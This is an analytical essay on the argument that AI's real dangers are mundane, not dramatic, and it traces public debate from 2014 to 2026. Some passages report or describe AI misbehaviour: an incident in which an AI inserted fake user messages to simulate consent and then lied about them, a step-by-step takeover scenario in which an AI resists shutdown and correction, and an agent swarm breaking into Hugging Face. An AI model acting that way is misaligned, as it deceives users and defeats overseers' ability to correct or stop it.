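# The argument that the real dangers of AI are mundane, not dramatic

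## What the argument says, and what "mundane" and "dramatic" can mean

The argument that the real dangers of AI are mundane is a reply to people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Its proponents say that the harms worth worrying about are ordinary, such as biased software, surveillance, bad decisions and careless use, and that a machine takeover is science fiction. Journalists, academics and officials have made versions of this argument since the mid-2010s. Some, including Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, respond to a one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others, such as Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), respond to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it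 and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Three academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, Marvin van Bekkum and Djoerd Hiemstra, make the argument compactly in an undated opinion article for Radboud Recharge. They begin with OpenAI's prediction of artificial general intelligence, a system that can perform a variety of tasks as people do, and later of systems more intelligent than people. They deny that this is realistic. They write that no general AI exists and that creating one would take a very long time, that AI systems cannot learn new things as humans can, and that a language model could not become conscious. They conclude that there is "no real risk of a science fiction scenario" in which AI wipes out humanity. They then list four dangers that they call real. Companies collect huge amounts of personal data to train their models. Facial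 recognition works badly on darker skin, and US police have repeatedly arrested the wrong man because of it. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and big technology companies grow more powerful. Other writers follow the same pattern. They take an image from science fiction, such as the Terminator or a machine obsessed with paper clips, deny that it is realistic, and list other dangers in its place.

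An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including planning and persuasion. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It can be slight, and people can correct it as long as they keep control. Loss of control is a state in which nobody can correct, restrain or shut down the systems.

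Some writers use "loss of control" for much smaller events. Steven Greenhut, in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), cites a British group's count of 1,664 "loss of control incidents" in 2026. In one, an AI system inserted fake user messages into its conversation to simulate consent, then told the user the messages were the user's own.

### Three strengths of the claim

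Someone who says the real danger of AI is biased software, not the Terminator, may mean any of three things. Evidence that would establish one of them may not support another.

The mildest version of the argument is that mundane risks matter too. A mundane risk is harm from AI through familiar causes such as error, bias, misuse, neglect or bad incentives, usually already seen in some form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes roughly this claim in a post on its Deeplinks blog, *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026). The post mentions HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as one of the many things people have meant by "AI", and then turns to automated bias in housing, employment and education. Documented cases such as the wrongful arrests are enough to support this claim, whether or not a takeover is possible.

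The priority claim, which is stronger, is that mundane risks deserve more attention than they get, whatever is true of dramatic ones. A dramatic risk is a sudden, large disaster of the kind films show, above all AI systems escaping control and killing or subduing humanity. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) grants that existential risk deserves "some attention" but objects to a fixation on it that ignores the problems of AI as it exists. As well as listing harms, someone defending a claim like this has to show how much attention the harms get now and what more of it would achieve. If the extra attention is to come at the expense of work on catastrophe, the defender also has to show that the two compete. The distraction argument is that they do, because talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harm.

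People's values also affect which dangers they prioritize. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper on how researchers divide up the study of AI and society, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out that people may disagree about whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or more to the worst off. Someone who puts the worst off first will probably work on AI and social justice even if AI takeover is a real possibility.

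The dismissal claim is that dramatic risks can be set aside because the real dangers are mundane. For example, another essay in Scientific American describes the real threat of AI as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Supporting this claim requires showing that the disaster cannot happen, or that it is so improbable or remote that nothing done about it now is worth the effort. A list of mundane harms cannot show that, because one danger does not rule out another. The Radboud academics do offer separate grounds for their denial, based on the pace and limits of AI. They also make all three claims within a page: the ordinary risks "require our attention right now", readers should focus on them, and the dramatic scenario poses no real risk.

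The grounds for dismissal vary, and some support less than they seem to. Greenhut's "yet" makes his headline a claim about timing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni also used timing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that superintelligent AI could be an existential threat. Etzioni cited a survey to show that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who retell the exchange, think Etzioni and Bostrom really differed over how important and tractable the problem was to work on at that time, a question of priority that the survey could not settle.

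The science writer Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the real counter-argument concerns the framing. He leaves numbers aside and says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and taught the public to defer to it. Evidence for his claim would bear on how far to trust an insider's estimate of the probability of extinction, but the probability itself would still have to be argued.

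Headlines can also turn one claim into another. A photo caption in the Jerusalem Post's *Forget robots* (2026) says the real danger "isn't a robot apocalypse" but biased data. The expert in the article, the computer scientist Shmuel Itzkowitz, does not dismiss that scenario. He calls AI a real danger to humanity, names flawed decisions that look objective as the central risk, and approves of binding safety tests and of companies that delay a product for safety.

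### What the contrast mixes together

Prunkl and Whittlestone examined an older pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers applied both to problems and to one another. They found that the labels conflated four things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Even a single author could switch between these meanings. Miles Brundage, in a career guide to AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, an algorithm already in use might deepen inequality irreversibly, which makes the issue near-term by its technology and long-term by its effects.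 Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such questions, partly because they belong to neither camp.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides also use terms for severity loosely. (Prunkl is one of the colleagues, so the two diagnoses are not fully independent.) Among critics of extinction talk, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing them, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who warns of extinction, does much the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". Swoboda and colleagues use "existential" only for extinction because,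 they say, the present debate is mostly about that, though they note that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias.

An essay in Scientific American uses "existential" in yet another sense. The danger it describes is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense": people who hand their judgments to algorithms gradually lose the ability to judge, and humanity survives in a poorer form. Because the word has so many meanings, a critic can argue against the risk of extinction and leave readers thinking that a disaster that kills millions has been ruled out too.

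"Mundane" and "dramatic" are confusing in some of the same ways, and in some new ones. The contrast combines at least six questions, and writers differ in which they use to separate mundane dangers from dramatic ones.

- How severe is the harm? Deepfakes and biased loan decisions are big problems in the Scientific American essay, but "hardly cataclysmic" next to a pandemic or the bombing of Hiroshima.
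- How soon does it come? The Radboud academics stress that their four risks are already here.
- How certain is it? Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's point was partly about certainty and partly about whether anyone can do useful work on a problem so far from experience.
- Is a machine or a person the cause? Franzen, a technology journalist, draws his line here. He doubts that a very capable AI would choose to exterminate people, and fears people who use AI "to kill and harm one another". His ordinary danger can be as deadly as anyone's dramatic one.
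- How sudden is it? The slow loss of human judgment is the opposite of an uprising. Slow does not have to mean small, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term accumulative risk for an existential catastrophe built up from many lesser harms.
- How familiar does it look? In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Hank Hoffmann, who chairs the University of Chicago's computer science department, calls "the cinematic version" overblown. He worries instead that AI writes software faster than people can verify it, while power grids and financial networks depend on reliable software. No one would film that, and a failure could still be enormous.

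### Three cases

A hypothetical welfare agency buys software to score benefit claims for fraud. The developers train it on past investigations, which focused mostly on immigrant neighbourhoods, so people there get higher scores. Officials stop payments to the highest scorers, and families wait months for an appeal. Itzkowitz lists welfare among the fields in which software may repeat the discrimination and errors in its data.

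Suppose an early-warning centre uses AI to read radar and satellite data, and the software falsely reports incoming missiles. The officers on duty have learned to trust it, the head of government has a few minutes to decide, and the country fires at an enemy that has not attacked. This case is also hypothetical, but misplaced trust in military software has occurred in practice. Grossman blames over-reliance on AI targeting for the US bombing of an elementary school in Iran, which killed over 100 children. He also cites Israeli officers who felt morally absolved of civilian deaths because they believed the machine had made the choice.

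Swoboda and colleagues describe, step by step, the takeover familiar from films. People find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he asked for gold and could no longer eat. Staying switched on and gathering resources help a system reach almost any goal, so an AI is likely to seek both. An AI that can improve its own design may quickly become far more capable. When its users notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal, it resists. A superintelligence would foresee and defeat their attempts, so misalignment would lead to loss of control.

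| Question | Biased benefits system | War on a false report | Takeover by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Grave for the families; no threat to humanity's survival | Up to nuclear war | Extinction or permanent subjection |
| Timing | Possible now | Possible wherever commanders rely on such software | Depends on future AI; the date is in dispute |
| Certainty | Well-understood mechanism | Familiar links in a hypothetical chain | In dispute; rests on reasoning about future systems |
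| Cause | Skewed data and trusting officials | A machine's mistake and a human order | The system's pursuit of a goal that people specified badly |
| Suddenness | Gradual | Minutes | Usually pictured as sudden |
| Familiarity | High | Ordinary cause, film-like outcome | Film-like, with an ordinary first step |

The war column is hard to classify because the war has an ordinary cause, a misreading and too much trust in a screen, but its outcome could be among the worst in history. Such a war requires no superintelligence and no machine with aims of its own. "Mundane" usually describes a cause and "dramatic" an outcome, so the same event can be both, and a person can say that the real dangers are mundane and still expect millions of deaths.

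Deliberate misuse can work the same way. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main ways people think AI could lead to extinction, one through accident and misuse and the other through misaligned goals. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. If someone used similar methods to design a plague, it would count as ordinary under Franzen's test, since a person caused it.

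Different evidence also bears on each case. Proof that superintelligence is a century away would make only the takeover less urgent, while proof that officers always check what the software reports would make only the false report less urgent.

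## How the argument has been used, 2014 to 2026

### 2014 to 2022: replies to Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. That August Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The early replies came largely from AI researchers, a field in which neither man worked.

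In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng made a comparison that people still repeat. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A crowded Mars might be an emergency in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". His claim was milder than the headline. He saw no path from the software of the day to anything that would "turn evil", but he allowed that such an AI might exist in hundreds or thousands of years. He worried more that machines would push people out of work faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. The interviewer presented Ng as an AI developer correcting people outside the field, but also mentioned another developer, Demis Hassabis, who had made an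 AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google.

Ng kept using the comparison, but over two years his argument shifted from timing to distraction. At a conference in March 2016, he said "killer robots" were not worth worrying about. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. Ng expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. On Quora, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence", adding that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" (*Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*). By March 2017, he was also arguing that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement, which he said Silicon Valley needed to own up to (Stanford Graduate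 School of Business, 2017).

Others also named jobs as the real danger. In mid-2016 Musk told the Code Conference, a technology industry event, that not all AI futures are benign. A writer at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, granted that Musk had described his fears "very rationally", then compared them to "Terminator-style science fiction". The writer dismissed the danger only for the present, saying it was clear "for the time being" that AI could not snuff out civilization. He or she considered mass dislocation of labour more likely, and worth planning a safety net for.

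*Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a June 2016 New York Times essay by Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, responded to warnings by Musk and Bostrom that, she wrote, had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing a distraction from the discrimination that developers were already building into software that categorizes people, which may worsen inequality at work, at home and in the courts. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

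Crawford's essay argues both that the mundane dangers of AI deserve priority and that talk of dramatic ones distracts from them. She does not try to show that an AI apex predator is impossible, and her "perhaps" allows for one.

That October she and the law professor Ryan Calo developed the case in the journal Nature, in a comment titled *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They had helped to organize four White House workshops on AI that year, and came away struck that hospitals and courts were using such systems while nobody had an agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on people. Crawford and Calo supported this with cases:

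- Google searches for first names common among black Americans were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches than searches for names associated with white people.
- Software that judges used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to flag black defendants wrongly as white ones.
- Chicago police used "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The maps made those people likelier targets for the police and did not reduce crime.
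- A program for predicting complications of pneumonia advised doctors to send patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care.

The last case involves only a gap in the records, not prejudice. Crawford and Calo wanted research to catch such errors by studying the institution along with the software, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to fund much more of it. They complained that hypothetical scenarios, above all an AI that rules or destroys humanity, had dominated public debate. But they counted thought experiments among the "valuable" responses to AI, and said only that these were not sufficient. Few later versions of the priority claim are as clear about what is missing and who should fund it.

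Two other documents from the autumn of 2016 were more dismissive. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, that September. Its panel of 17, mostly academics, looked at what AI would do in a typical North American city and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The word "imminent" limits the claim to the near future. The panel was concerned about lost jobs and unequally shared benefits. It also thought that regulating AI in general would be a mistake, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ between fields.

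*No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, the Etzioni article that Dafoe and Russell answered, appeared in MIT Technology Review later the same month. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% considered it "beyond the foreseeable horizon", but three-quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence at some point. He had not asked whether it would be dangerous, although his headline was about a threat. He also did not name a mundane danger, but complained that gloomy predictions overlook the good AI could do, for example by preventing medical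 errors and car accidents.

Musk called AI an existential risk again in July 2017, in a speech to the National Governors Association. The philosopher Don Howard replied with *Apocalyptomania* on his blog at the University of Notre Dame. He called the apocalypse fictional and said that obsessing about it distracts people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, technological unemployment and surveillance. Howard made both the dismissal claim and the distraction argument, and he listed more dangers than Ng or Crawford. Musk and Hawking shared his concern about autonomous weapons, however, and had both signed an open letter against them in 2015.

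Howard illustrated his post with a still from *Terminator 2*. Editors had used similar pictures for years, and people on both sides of the argument complained. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, wrote on its website that articles about Hawking's warnings typically came with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He objected that such pictures suggest the danger is a machine becoming conscious or malicious, whereas he worried about a very competent machine with the wrong goals. On the other side, a project called Better Images of AI began offering editors free alternatives in 2021, arguing that science-fiction pictures hide what the technology already does to people. Neither complaint had much effect. In September 2026 VentureBeat ran Franzen's essay against extinction fears under an AI-generated picture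 of a robot staring at knives, and The Nation ran an essay taking the opposite view under a photograph of a humanoid robot with Donald Trump's face.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, was the most influential addition to the list of real dangers between 2018 and 2022. It criticized ever larger language models for their energy use, for the biases in training text that nobody had examined, and for fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. It was not written as a reply to warnings of extinction, but two years later people who feared extinction cited it in support of their own case.

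### 2023 to 2025: open letters and summits

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it. Its drafters raised familiar worries about propaganda and the automation of all jobs, along with a dramatic one about humanity losing control of civilization. They cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other research, to support their statement that AI poses profound risks.

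The four researchers listed on that paper objected in a joint statement within days. They said the harms of AI are real and present and come from what people and companies do, and they warned against being distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers and taking of data to build products that profit a few firms, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They asked for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and methods. They combined the priority claim with a distraction argument, and came close to the dismissal claim by calling the alternative a fantasy.

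Not everyone fitted one camp. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter and, in the same week, made the mildest version of the argument in an essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He wrote that a system does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems, and that there was plenty to worry about whether or not superintelligence was near. He was thinking of criminals and propagandists with access to unreliable chatbots.

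The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories. Some replies were about the coverage. A critic in Truthdig called the fears speculative and compared the mood to the story of Frankenstein, in which the scientist fears his creation. Flux (2023) published the complaint that elite media turned mostly to industry leaders, computer scientists and officials, while marginalizing people who already knew the "devastating impacts" of AI. Like Crawford's complaint in 2016, this one is about who gets to define the danger.

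In June 2023, the editors of Nature made the argument in an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Crawford and Calo had made a similar case in the journal seven years earlier, as outside contributors. The editors were blunter, calling in their headline for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, where Crawford and Calo had wanted other research funded as well.

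In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the first day Kamala Harris, then US vice president, accepted in a speech at the American embassy in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger millions and required global action. She then applied the word "existential", which people used for such threats, to harms suffered by individuals. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial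 recognition.

Harris's speech was a careful example of an official saying that mundane risks matter too, since she did not dismiss any others. But she played on the word "existential" by applying it to a man who loses his health cover. Although the stakes are as high as they can be for him, using the word this way removes its main use, which is to distinguish a catastrophe for one person from a catastrophe for all of humanity.

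In February 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a follow-up to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Trump had by then revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Crawford had also used the word "hand-wringing" in 2016 about the same kind of fear, but she wanted more scrutiny of AI and Vance wanted less. The dangers he listed were excessive regulation that could kill a young industry, authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and ideological bias in the models. He also suggested that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules will benefit. The critics also list authoritarian surveillance, but over-regulation, which took up much of the speech, is not a danger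 of AI. On the same trip, Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

### September 2026: the warnings

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's case was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, not that it was fake. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop self-improving superintelligence.

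The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate that carried weight because of his position. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

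On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay of about 3,800 words calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), his two reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. This prediction of a loss of control, with the harm measured in money, is much less extreme than Hubinger's and easier to check.

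Other executives agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Hassabis also supported a slower pace. According to Sunil, Altman named two threats: people could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. The second is a form of concentrated power, which the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement had listed among AI's real harms.

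Public opinion seems to have shifted too. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research survey, dated 9 September and based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% saw an eventual threat to human survival from advanced AI as at least somewhat likely. In the same survey, 80% expected many people to lose their jobs over the next five to ten years. Blue Rose works with Democrats, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had criticized its earlier AI polling for leading questions, so the percentages call for some caution. Taken at face value, the figures mean that at least 44% of respondents expected both.

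### Replies from the left

Three essays of 14 September show how divided the left was. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote that speculating about what technology billionaires really believe would waste time. Whatever they believe, she called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way" to avoid harms that people already know about, such as those from data centres and AI war machines. She found the timing suspicious because the warnings arrived as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Because she set aside the executives' sincerity and argued only that the warnings were a distraction, she did not have to show that they were false.

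Philip Ball was more willing than Lennard to call the fears fantasies. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but that journalists had failed to question them, for example by asking Hubinger where his 10% came from. He wanted urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse imagery, violations of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He was equally sceptical of optimists such as Hassabis, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

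Ball also mocked Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, for telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts say this. Futrelle (2026), also on the left, shared Sanders's concern in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation. He treated the Hugging Face attack and the disclosures that followed it as signs of an infestation, and his editors summarized the lesson as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". He and Lennard wanted to restrain the same companies but disagreed about whether the companies' own warnings helped with that.

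Gebru, who by then ran the Distributed AI Research Institute and had just won a Right Livelihood Award, stated the position most firmly. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, she called claims of existential risk overblown. She said executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast interview with the journalist Gil Duran a month later, highlights the environmental toll of data centres, which Gebru considers not really necessary. In 2021 she had criticized the energy use of language models as one problem among several, but by late 2026 data centres had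 become a leading example of AI's mundane harms.

Franzen, who describes himself as progressive and a consistent Democratic voter, thought that Trump was right not to overreact to fears of extinction. He also thought that Trump's administration had supplied the clearest evidence of human misuse of AI, which he feared more than extinction. He nevertheless saw "tremendous value" in domestic and international action on AI security.

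### Trump, Vance and the right

Trump answered in six social media posts on the same Monday as Lennard and Ball. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as the "Hoax Buster", breaking the hoax that AI would take over and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He said the fear was wilder than the investigation into his ties to Russia or what he called the global warming scam. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

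Trump made only the dismissal claim. In the posts that the press quoted, he dismissed the danger from robots without naming a mundane one, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs or deepfakes. He warned instead of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and of China overtaking the United States, which are threats to AI or to America's lead in it rather than dangers from AI. He came closest to admitting a danger from AI when he said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, without saying what they were. According to ABC News, his government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, a step that seems inconsistent with the idea that there is nothing to fear.

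*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage and agreed with him that people were too alarmed. Sacks and Lennard both thought the warnings were conveniently timed, but Lennard thought they served AI executives, while Sacks thought they served opponents of the AI boom.

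Vance was less absolute than Trump. "There are obviously risks to AI," he told reporters that Monday, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), and he said the administration was concerned about the pace of development. He found it weird that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not say what hidden aim he suspected or which risks he meant, and he told Americans that they should not be scared of anything.

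Within two days, in an interview with the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's warnings were "not about regulatory capture". This contradicts the most natural reading of the Trojan horse, and also Gebru, who used the same phrase a fortnight later to accuse the companies. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes his advice to the laboratories: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences. The concrete danger he named was a hacking tool that he said Anthropic's newest models had produced, and other companies were desperate for defences they could not get. Vance mocked the idea of global governance for AI, but the danger he offered instead was mundane by the usual test, because it involved people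 using software to break into other people's computers.

The writer Michael Lind (2026) made a more detailed version of the argument from this side in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. He argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with any threat from AI, and that "there is no 'one' AI" to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce, national security and so on. The AI100 panel had reached much the same view of regulation ten years earlier. Lind noted that Trump agreed with Lina Khan, Biden's former competition regulator. Trump had posted on 19 September that his government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system in "looking for BAD", and Khan had written that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

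There is less agreement than Lind suggests. Khan also said that officials must pursue new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws, and Trump promised not to hinder the industry in any way. Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly follow harm, so relying mainly on them makes sense for fraud or defective products, but for extinction only if the chance is negligible, which is the point in dispute. In early October Vance made the same comparison as Lind, whether or not he took it from Lind. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that he likened the commotion over AI, and attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the pandemic.

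By then the White House had moved away from calling the matter a hoax. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that on 29 September Trump and the leaders of several companies, among them Musk, Amodei, Huang and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed voluntary safety standards. Trump praised the executives as "the most brilliant people in the world". Two weeks earlier he had accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

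### How the list of real dangers changed

Over twelve years, critics have added to the list of mundane dangers and seldom removed any. The job losses Ng warned about and the biased software Crawford described are still on it, alongside dangers that hardly featured in 2016. Data centres are the clearest case. When Crawford and Calo described that year's White House workshops, they mentioned data centres among the promises of AI, because it might cut their energy costs. Ten years later, data centres were a major issue in the midterm elections, and Lennard and Gebru put them near the top of the list of dangers.

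AI weapons came into use during this period. In 2017, Howard worried about autonomous weapons as a coming policy problem. Lennard later described AI war machines as an existing harm, and Grossman cited a bombed school.

The contrast between "real" and "film-like" dangers is hardest to maintain with AI agents. In 2016 critics told people to ignore stories like that of a program escaping its makers and breaking into other computers. After July 2026 critics had an actual break-in to explain, and Ball, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, attributed it to poor security at OpenAI. On this account the break-in is mundane and belongs with fraud and deepfakes among the real dangers. People who fear an AI takeover cite the same event as evidence for their view.

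| Years | Dangers named as the real ones | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Job losses; biased software in policing, courts, lending and hiring | Ng; Niskanen Center; Crawford; Crawford and Calo |
| 2017 | Autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment, surveillance | Howard |
| 2021–2023 | Energy use, exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic media, concentrated power; wrongful imprisonment and deepfake abuse | "Stochastic Parrots" authors; Harris |
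| 2025 | Over-regulation, authoritarian use, ideological bias in models | Vance |
| 2026 | Data centres and AI in war | Lennard; Gebru |
| 2026 | Fraud, child abuse imagery, copyright violations, deepfakes, poorly secured agents | Ball |
| 2026 | Hacking tools without matching defences | Vance |
| 2026 | None from AI itself; a "conspiracy" against AI, and China taking the lead | Trump |

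## The view that dramatic scenarios are not credible

Trump and the Radboud academics dismissed the idea of an AI takeover in a few sentences, but other sceptics have argued the point at length. Some say nobody has described the danger precisely enough to act on. Others accept the usual description and argue that people would slow or stop the process long before it killed anyone.

### An ill-defined danger

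The blogger Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, responded to the September warnings by asking what exactly the risk is. He treats risk as a product of three quantities:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. For a river town, H might be the chance of a flood in a given year, E the value of the houses, and V the share of that value a flood would destroy. For extinction, E is enormous because it covers all human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But the hazard is just "AI", a term Benthall thinks is too imprecise for a discussion of human extinction. He also mocks the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which he attributes to Samuel Marks, and asks what could be similarly bad.

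Philosophers have an answer to that, such as an inescapable tyranny. The hazard is also less vague than Benthall suggests, because people who fear a takeover describe a particular kind of system that pursues a badly specified goal and resists attempts to switch it off. But they lack a sound way to put a number on H.

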